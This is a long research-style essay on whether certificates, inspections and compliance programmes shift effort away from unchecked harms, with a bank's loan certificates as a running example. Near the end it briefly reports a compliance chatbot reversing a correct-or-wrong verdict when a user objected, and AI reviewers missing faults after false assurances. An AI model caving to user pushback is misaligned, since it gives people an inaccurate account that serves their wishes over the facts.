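The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. One of its tests crashes a car's front corner into a barrier at 40 mph. For five years, the institute used this test to rate only the driver's side.

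IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of passenger-side small overlap tests on seven small SUVs that all had the institute's top rating, "good", on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on both sides. Of the others, three were "acceptable", two were "marginal" and the Toyota RAV4 was "poor", according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*.

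Ford's Escape shows how such a gap can arise. According to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018), Ford reinforced the driver's side for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gave the car a poor rating for passenger protection, and an engineer there said disparities like this were why it had begun rating the passenger's side.

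After those ratings began in 2017, five of seven small SUVs in one later round earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. But *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs’ Lagging Rear Passenger Protection* reports that when the institute updated a different frontal test, which dated from 1995, only two of 15 small SUVs protected rear passengers well enough for a good rating.

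The crash tests show that manufacturers often improved the part of the car that affected their rating and left other parts alone. They don't show that passengers became less safe, because passengers in older models may have been in just as much danger. To find out whether effort moved, researchers would need passenger-side results from before the driver's test existed. The nursing home evidence is better in this respect because it includes measurements from before and after publication.

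Volkswagen went much further and installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced this in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

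This was illegal, whereas a carmaker could legally ignore an unrated seat. But both depended on engineers knowing exactly what the test involved. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which the software did not recognise as a test.

### Inspections that reduced harm overall

California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs.

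Random selection matters because careful employers might otherwise invite inspections, or regulators might focus on dangerous workplaces. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers also compared changes over time, so a workplace that had always been safer could not produce the result by itself.

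Inspectors look for breaches of particular rules, but the researchers counted all injuries. If employers had only moved effort from one hazard to another, there would be little reason to expect the total to fall. Some hazards the inspectors didn't check may still have got worse, but the study shows that any injuries this added were fewer than the injuries prevented. In the earlier worked example, a certificate likewise reduced both uncertified care and total harm.

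Hospitals provide similar evidence. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared patients admitted during the week of an accreditation visit with those admitted to the same hospitals in the weeks before and after. Patients admitted during the visit were slightly less likely to die within 30 days. Patients did not know when inspectors would come, so healthier people are unlikely to have chosen those weeks.

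Hospital staff can tidy a corridor or complete missing paperwork for an inspector, but they can't reduce deaths in the same way. If they had neglected patients to impress the inspectors, deaths should have risen. The inspectors' presence may instead have made staff more careful in general. If so, they treated patients less carefully for the rest of the year.

### Care that lasts as long as the visit

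In 2008, the government introduced a five-star rating for nursing homes that relies heavily on inspectors' citations, as Lu (2023) told a Senate committee. Inspectors check far more than the original published figures covered, so homes have less reason to neglect what those figures left out, at least while inspectors are there.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records from nearly all American nursing homes to study what happens around inspections. On the day of the largest response, nurses at an average home worked 10.2 more hours in total and nursing assistants worked 6.6 more. Admissions fell by up to 9 per cent. Temporary discharges rose by up to 4 per cent, mostly because homes sent residents to hospital and took them back within two weeks. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection did.

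Some of this extra care was possible because homes had turned people away or sent them to hospital, and so could give each remaining resident more attention. An inspector who looked only at the residents still in the building would not notice the people who had missed out.

By law, the homes should not know when an inspection is coming, but Chen and Dillender mention anecdotes suggesting that some do. They could not tell how much homes prepared in advance because the records of when inspections began were unreliable. They also cite a similar finding by Zou that where monitors measure air pollution only on certain days, local areas pollute less on those days.

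Even so, the inspections were useful. Sicker and healthier people may choose different homes, so Chen and Dillender compared patients who happened to live nearer a highly rated home with those who lived nearer a poorly rated one. Staying in a home with an above-average rating reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. The ratings predicted deaths better among homes that added fewer staff hours for the inspection.

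Chen and Dillender also followed homes after 14 kinds of citation. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the problem the inspector had identified, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. They found limited evidence that citations affected other aspects of quality, for better or worse.

### Who chooses to be certified

Most certification is voluntary, so certified companies may have been more careful than others before they were certified. OHSAS 18001 was a workplace safety standard that required companies to have certain procedures, not a low injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether companies certified to it were safer.

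Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21 per cent lower chance that a company would adopt the standard within two years. For cases serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 36 per cent. Safer companies were therefore more likely to seek certification. After certification, they had 20 per cent fewer cases than similar companies without it.

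Bureau Veritas sells certification, so it has an interest in this result. Comparing similar companies reduces selection bias but can't remove all of it. For example, a company might seek certification because it has just hired a manager who cares about safety, and that manager might have reduced injuries even without a certificate.

Studies of hospital accreditation have the same difficulty. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none found that accreditation made outcomes worse overall. But some of the studies compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards to hospitals that didn't, and a well-run hospital may both comply more closely and treat patients better.

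*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* instead tracked changes over time and found no significant overall gains. Deaths in hospital may have increased. Deaths from heart attacks also rose, which the researchers thought made it less likely that any increase came from accredited hospitals attracting sicker patients.

Certification can also attract less careful companies. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared more than 500,000 popular websites and found that 5.4 per cent of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for problems such as spyware and junk email. Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board.

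In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman blames adverse selection on TRUSTe's lack of substantial checking. Sites that visitors have good reason to distrust gain the most from looking trustworthy, so their operators will be especially keen to get the seal if it is easy to get.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's finding, saying that about 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both could be right, because the seal might have led each site to improve its privacy practices while also attracting sites that were worse than average in other ways. Edelman's comparison can't show whether the seal made any site more or less careful, but it does show that customers shouldn't treat a privacy seal as evidence that a site is safe in general.

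A certificate for the bank's four loan rules could attract careless lenders for the same reason, since a lender can meet all four without checking anyone's income.

### Who pays the checker

A certificate can also fail because the checker has a reason to approve everyone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must submit yearly reports from private auditors they choose and pay. Plants in one comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing pollution readings.

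In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at about half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, with a fee of 45,000 rupees that was enough to cover the work. A separate team repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

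Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Because each plant got all four changes, Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed. They also measured only the pollutants that auditors already measured, so they could not have detected an increase in others.

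The software that verifies loan certificates isn't competing for the bank's business. But if a policy requires someone to confirm each applicant's income, the bank might hire a company that confirms every figure quickly and asks few questions. To prevent this, a regulator could choose the company, pay it from a fund that all banks contribute to, and check a sample of its answers against payslips.

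### Predictable rules and hidden harms

Whether a check draws effort away from other harms seems to depend partly on whether the two kinds of work overlap. The time nurses spend on published measures can leave them less time for residents' quality of life, but an employer who reorganises a workshop to satisfy an inspector may remove several hazards at once. Both effects are probably weaker at the bank, because software checks its four rules.

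It matters whether a company can predict when a check will happen and what it will cover. Nursing homes could add staff for the few days of an inspection, and Volkswagen's cars could run cleanly for the few minutes of a test. Neither trick would work if every loan needed a certificate, because the bank would have no unchecked days. In this respect, certificates for individual decisions are better than most of the older schemes.

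However, the bank knows that the check will cover the same four rules every time. Suppose the cap applies only to the interest rate, and the bank adds an account fee of $15 a month to the $12,000 loan. The borrower then pays about as much as at a rate of 14 per cent, but the certificate still correctly shows 11.5 per cent. The bank has moved the harm that the cap was meant to prevent to a charge that no rule covers, without reducing it.

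Who can see the unchecked harm also matters. Employers know when workers are injured, and injuries cost them money in compensation, so they have a reason to care about hazards the inspector didn't mention. Car buyers could not see how weak the passenger's side was until someone tested it. An unaffordable loan falls between the two. The bank will notice a borrower who stops paying, but not one who skips meals to keep up the payments. If the bank wrongly refuses someone, it will probably never find out.

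Unannounced checks could make these harms easier to find. After the bank has paid out its loans, a regulator could pick one in five, the same proportion as in Gujarat, and compare the recorded income with the borrower's payslip. If each comparison cost $15, the checks would add $3 to the average cost of a loan.

The regulator would also need a large enough penalty to change the bank's behaviour. Suppose, as before, that a $15 call to an employer prevents an unaffordable loan in one application out of 200 and saves the bank an average of $10 in bad debts, and that borrowers never sue. The bank needs another $5 of savings to justify the call. If the regulator checked one loan in five, a fine of more than $5,000 for each unaffordable loan it found would be enough. If it checked only one in 50, its costs would fall to 30 cents per loan, but the fine would have to exceed $50,000.

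If these checks always looked at income, the bank might start to neglect something else, such as hidden fees or whether the borrower's job was about to end. The regulator could avoid this by changing what it examined each month, or by asking a sample of borrowers how they were coping with their loans.

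## Whether compliance programmes replace care inside organisations

Since the 1960s, American employers have introduced anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and training, partly to protect themselves in court. Judges have often accepted these as signs of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. In one large study, two of the most popular measures against sexual harassment were followed by a fall in the number of women managers. But some companies have done much more to protect privacy than the rules require, and a programme adopted for show can turn into a real one.

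### How a policy comes to stand for compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law (not the Edelman who studied privacy seals), developed the main theory of *symbolic compliance*. An organisation complies symbolically when it adopts the visible forms of compliance but barely changes the conduct they are meant to govern.

Her theory starts with vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but doesn't list what an employer must do to prevent it. Employers who want to show they comply therefore adopt measures outsiders can see, such as an equal-opportunity office, a written policy or a grievance procedure. Lawyers and consultants recommend the same measures to one client after another until most large employers have them.

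A measure can spread like this without reducing discrimination, as when an equal-opportunity officer has no power to overrule a manager. Managers, lawyers and even employees still come to think of the measure as what the law requires, and employers' lawyers present it in court as evidence of fairness. Many judges once led or represented large organisations, so they tend to find this argument natural. Their rulings show other employers that the measure helps in court, so more adopt it. Edelman called this process *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations that a law regulates end up determining much of what it means.

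In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the part of the theory about judges on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for *deference*, where a judge treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it was adequate. Deference became more common over the period.

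Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, report that trial judges deferred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

In a 1984 case, a hospital said it had dismissed a worker as part of a staff reduction, although he was the only person it dismissed. The personnel director had told him that filing a grievance would be useless. The appeal court still held it against him that he had not filed one, and overturned the trial court's finding of race discrimination.

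The odds that the worker won anything were about two-thirds lower for each measure a judge deferred to. This drop was nearly as large as the one for each measure a judge examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many measures as they examined and approved.

Judges might have decided for the employer first and mentioned its policies only to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, but the link between mentioning policies and ruling for the employer remained when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was also stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise sided with workers more often. Either way, an employer who read these opinions would conclude that having a policy helps in court.

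The sample ends in 1999, so judges may treat policies differently now. But if they treated AI audits the way the judges in the sample treated grievance procedures, an audit under California's SB 813 could protect a company more than the legislature intended.

### Compliance bought like insurance

Companies also build compliance programmes with prosecutors in mind. Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have allowed lower fines for convicted organisations that had an effective programme. Laufer (1999), in *Paradox of Compliance*, compares such programmes to insurance. He expects a company to spend only as much as it needs to blame an offence on an employee. Insurance can make people less careful about what they have insured, which economists call *moral hazard*, and Laufer thinks compliance programmes can make companies less careful in the same way.

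Laufer's evidence is indirect. Federal courts sentenced 220 organisations under the sentencing guidelines in 1997, and only one had a programme the court considered effective. This may be because companies with good programmes rarely commit crimes, but Laufer suspects that even weak programmes persuade prosecutors to settle with a company or pursue its employees instead, because prosecutors have no accepted way to measure whether a programme works.

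Certificates could also help a company shift blame. Some of the receipt formats described earlier record who approved an action. A bank could use that record to blame a loan officer who had approved 400 applications in a day, even if the bank had set that quota.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that the features courts look for in a compliance programme are easy to copy, and that a court can't easily tell afterwards whether the programme worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can buy a convincing imitation. An honest company may have to buy the same features too, on top of whatever already keeps its staff within the law, because a court would treat it harshly without them. As a result, the law deters too little misconduct and companies waste a lot of money.

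Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes prevent misconduct. In interviews at four large Canadian companies, 57 employees could give almost no examples of an ethics code changing what they did. She also found three large studies of the kind of programme the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it deterred violations. In the most recent, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated breaches of workplace safety law. Companies in trouble may be quicker to adopt programmes, so the study is better evidence that programmes fail to prevent violations than that they cause them.

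Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, observed in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital reviews its surgeons' results but never look at the results themselves. He argued that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Staff may keep the audit separate from their real work and complete the paperwork only to satisfy it, or the audit may change the work itself, so that staff concentrate on whatever they can document.

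A certificate for a single loan avoids part of this problem, because it tests the loan's actual interest rate rather than whether the bank has a pricing policy. But if the bank's managers saw a monthly report showing that 100 per cent of loans had valid certificates, they might still come to regard that figure as the measure of good lending.

### The harassment defence

A defence against harassment claims is the closest American test of a safe harbour that companies can earn by completing formalities. The Supreme Court created it in 1998 in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is generally liable when a supervisor harasses a worker, but it can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. The defence isn't available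 if the harassment led to a formal act such as dismissal or demotion.

Krawiec describes lower courts that came close to treating an anti-harassment policy as enough by itself, though the Court had not said it was. In 2002, an appeal court ruled for a Tennessee state agency because the agency had a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure that the worker had not used. In another case, a supermarket worker complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment, because its policy named other people to tell. But an employer with only a general anti-discrimination policy lost because it had nothing specifically on sexual harassment.

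In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), which Krieger and colleagues discuss, the employer's policy told workers to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the man the plaintiff accused. The policy didn't promise protection from retaliation, and she testified that she and several colleagues had been too afraid to complain. The court acknowledged the problem with reporting to the supervisor but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

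These policies were supposed to prevent the harm that occurred, so a rule existed but was badly specified. Requiring a complaint procedure does not achieve its purpose if people are afraid to use it.

In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev studied whether the measures that courts accepted help. They followed 805 American companies over 32 years. Reliable figures on harassment are hard to get, so they counted women managers instead, reasoning that women who are harassed often leave their jobs.

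| Measure a company introduced | What it usually involves | Women managers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Formal grievance procedure | Workers file a complaint, which often leads to retaliation | Fewer |
| Training for all employees | A list of forbidden behaviour, which treats men as likely offenders | Fewer |
| Training for managers | How to notice trouble early and step in | More |

These are averages, and the results varied with how many women a company already had in management. Some companies might also have introduced grievance procedures after a scandal, and the scandal might have driven women away. That explanation is less convincing for the whole pattern, because a scandal could also prompt manager training, which had the opposite result.

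A judge who asks only whether a company ran a training session can't tell helpful training from harmful training. The defence therefore gives employers a reason to offer training but little reason to find out which kind works. Earlier research by Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which Krieger and colleagues cite, similarly found that some efforts to promote women and minorities worked better than others. Specific goals for which someone would hold the company accountable were effective, while diversity training and evaluations did little.

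Employers could have learned much of this by asking their own staff, but a worker's lawyer could have used the answers in court.

### When vague rules led to more care

In Edelman's theory, vague law leads to empty symbols. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported more encouraging findings in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. American and German officers tended to have senior positions and a say in product design. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant satisfying specific legal requirements.

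The American officers said that uncertainty about the rules had strengthened their position. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without first defining them in detail, so companies had to consider what customers would expect and what the regulator might object to next. State laws also required companies to announce data breaches, which gave executives another reason to listen to the officers.

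Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers who were known as leaders, so the officers' companies were probably better than average. The officers were also describing their own work. Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers and other technology workers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that the privacy officers' ideas often failed to reach the people who built the products.

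Even so, the contrast with employment law suggests that vague rules encourage care as long as companies don't know in advance exactly what will satisfy the authorities. The privacy regulator could raise its expectations at any time, and a breach would become public. In employment law, a biased promotion decision usually stays hidden, and courts had already signalled that a policy and a complaint procedure would do much to satisfy them. A safe harbour for certified decisions would remove the uncertainty about what the authorities will accept.

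In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that health care organisations that invested in data security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. But the benefit was smaller when regulation required the investment. An organisation that chooses its own safeguards may pick the ones it needs most, whereas a required safeguard may address a risk it doesn't have. Organisations that invest voluntarily may also be more careful in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

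Their *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) comes closer to certification because it studied hospitals that declared they had met federal standards for using electronic health records, which included reviewing security risks. Compared with similar hospitals, they had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but saw no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later. The declaration had no detectable link with deliberate breaches by insiders. The effect of a certificate can therefore vary with the type of harm and change over time.

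### Programmes that become real

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's 2016 book on her theory, asks under what conditions symbolic measures might be effective. Other researchers have found a few such conditions.

A programme adopted for show can begin to affect decisions because of the people hired to run it. András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method largely for show, while officials went on dividing the money as before. The agency needed trained staff to keep up appearances, and some of the people it hired believed in the method. As they gained influence, the agency began to use it. Similarly, a credit specialist hired to write rules for a bank's certificates might want to know whether borrowers can afford their loans.

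Inspection also seems to help. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had promised to monitor their own compliance with air-pollution law. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if the promise was made without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were less likely to keep it. A lenient regime that relied on certificates alone would therefore work worst for the companies that most needed to improve.

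Gray and Silbey's *Governing Inside the Organization* (2014), based on fieldwork on safety at several sites, found that staff saw regulators as allies, threats or obstacles, depending on their own expertise and authority and whether they had a continuing relationship with the regulator. Software that verifies proofs can't build such a relationship. If it replaced a regulator's visits to the bank, loan officers who noticed something wrong might have no one outside the bank they trusted enough to tell.

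### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced some of the first evidence on how companies respond to required AI audits. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

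For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, or it might have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided that the law didn't apply.

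In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city was enforcing the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants often don't know that software assessed them.

The audits centre on an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. New York's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and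 keep using the tool without breaking this law. But publishing it would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, so employers with low ratios have a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool.

The four-fifths rule can also mislead. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If a tool passes 10,000 of 100,000 men and 8,200 of 100,000 women, the ratio of 0.82 meets the rule, although 1,800 more women would have passed at the men's rate. The rule doesn't measure whether a tool chooses well, since a tool that picked applicants at random would usually have a ratio near 1.

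For tools that score applicants, New York's auditors compare how often each group scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above it, the ratio of the two rates is 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, it will interview no women.

The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of these, such as Black women. They don't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone with a speech impairment could have excellent published results. Nobody has yet shown whether employers with published audits became more or less careful about harms like these.

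### Audits and checkers for other AI systems

AI audits often concentrate on the model, although harm can come from how people and other software use it. A test of the bank's model alone would miss the swapped digits, for example. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3 per cent the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how AI systems interact with their surroundings or how their parts work together. About two-thirds of those 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one.

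In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside reviewers examine both a system's results and how an organisation built and runs it. Reviewers would interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects. These interviews could reveal an equal-opportunity officer with no authority, or a loan officer with no time to call employers. The team tried the method on a system for sorting business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They have not yet tested whether organisations cause less harm after such a review.

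Many smaller companies will first encounter AI law through an online questionnaire. Tao and colleagues studied 12 tools for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. These tools now do some of what lawyers and consultants did for civil rights law, which was to turn a complicated statute into steps a company can complete. Ten of the 12 cover whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five cover each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as checking data and providing human oversight. A company could easily come to think that compliance means finding out its system's risk category.

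None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues warn that users could leave out facts or reword their descriptions until they got a more favourable result. One chatbot concluded that a system was prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when a user objected. The first answer was wrong, but the chatbot might also have changed a correct answer if a user had objected. If a bank relied on such a tool to decide which rules its loan certificates should cover, it could overlook data quality and human oversight before it issued any certificates.

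## Whether a passed check changes how people judge a decision

A loan officer who sees that an AI system's decision has passed four checks may look less closely at everything else. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing people certified AI decisions with errors the certificate does not cover. The closest experiment used AI models as reviewers, and false assurances made them miss more faults.

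Research on people gives four reasons to expect something similar. People may treat a minimum as a target, or treat a moral duty as something they can pay to ignore. They may feel that doing one right thing excuses them from doing another, or stop looking for errors once a machine has approved a decision. Some of this research has held up much better than the rest.

### Minimums that become targets

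In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had pairs of people play a game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to the other, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum gift or leave the choice free.

Agents gave about 23 points on average when the principal set no minimum and 17.5 when the principal set a minimum of 10. A minimum of 5 cut the average by about half. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it forced agents to give nearly as much as they would have chosen to give. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

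In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the game four times with 476 people, using the two lower minimums. Many agents again gave less under control, but the principal's loss from this was usually no larger than the gain from ruling out very small gifts. The loss clearly exceeded the gain only in an extra version where 228 people earned a flat fee whatever they chose. Studies that ask people to imagine a decision may therefore exaggerate the effect. In other versions of the game, the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

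Loan officers are unlikely to feel personally insulted by a law that requires every lender to certify its loans, though a manager who demands certificates from only one officer might well cause offence. The game also involves only one kind of generosity, so it mostly predicts what happens to certified constraints. It suggests that a bank with a 12 per cent cap might charge 11.9 per cent instead of 10. Care over affordability would fall too only if the officers' resentment spread to work the rules don't mention.

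### Fines at the day-care centre

In 1998, parents at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, often collected their children late, so a teacher had to wait with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals at ten centres for 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $3) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They dropped it without explanation in the seventeenth week.

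| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that fined parents in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A popular explanation is that the fine turned a moral duty into a service with a price. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The parents' contract with the centre didn't mention lateness, so they might have worried that it would eventually exclude their child. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

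If this second explanation is right, publishing the bank's four rules could have the same effect on loan officers by removing the kind of uncertainty that seems to have made some American companies more careful about privacy.

The result may not be typical. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, described the day-care problem to people in an online survey and asked what they would do. Fines reduced intended lateness, and there was very little sign that they weakened people's sense of obligation. When the fines ended, people went back to their earlier answers. However, the situation was hypothetical, so the answers may not match what parents do when a teacher is actually waiting.

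*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at 32 centres in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced a fine. The town had consulted parents on the design and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study compares one year with the next, without a control group, so it can't show which feature mattered. But the threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, because parents in Asnières knew that a fine was not the worst that could happen. Ordinary liability could be a similar threat for a certified bank.

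### Excused by a good deed

In 2001, the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people who had just selected a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. This is an example of *moral licensing*, in which a good act makes people more willing to do something questionable afterwards. On this theory, a bank employee who has just certified that a loan is free of discrimination might worry less about whether the borrower can afford the loan.

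Two early reviews pooled 91 and 106 studies and found average moral licensing effects of 0.31 and 0.32 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for this bias. One reduced the average effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

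Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, randomly selected studies that could run online and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the 25 original findings but only 8 per cent of the repeats. In another 20 per cent of the repeats, a good act led to more good behaviour, and the remaining 72 per cent showed no clear effect.

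Whether participants are being watched may explain some of the difference. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 people. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 standard deviations when someone was watching and about zero when nobody was. People may care more about having a good deed to show others than about privately feeling they have done enough good, and online studies rarely give them an audience.

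Moral licensing is probably a greater risk among the executives who adopt certificates and present them to regulators than among loan officers. A certificate is a good deed that the bank can point to, but loan officers haven't done anything to feel proud of when software runs the checks.

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest are a closer comparison, because they have met a formal requirement and must still decide how honest to be. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had better information. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. On average they suggested about $20 when their conflict stayed secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so disclosure left them with less money.

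*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a similar result with house prices, and a later replication confirmed the advisers' part of it. Some of the advisers' exaggeration was tactical, because they expected the people they advised to discount what they said. But people also judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first, as moral licensing would predict.

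Professionals may react differently from laypeople. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosing a conflict of interest typically made the advice of working doctors and financial advisers less biased. When members of the public played these roles, disclosure tended to make financial advice more biased and medical advice less biased. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds people how others in their role are expected to behave. A certificate might therefore make loan officers more careful at a bank that puts borrowers first, and less careful at one that rewards them for the number of loans they approve.

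### Accepting what a machine approves

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A certificate is more likely to make people miss a problem, since the bank's four rules contain no advice about income. But recent experiments have mostly measured how often people follow wrong advice.

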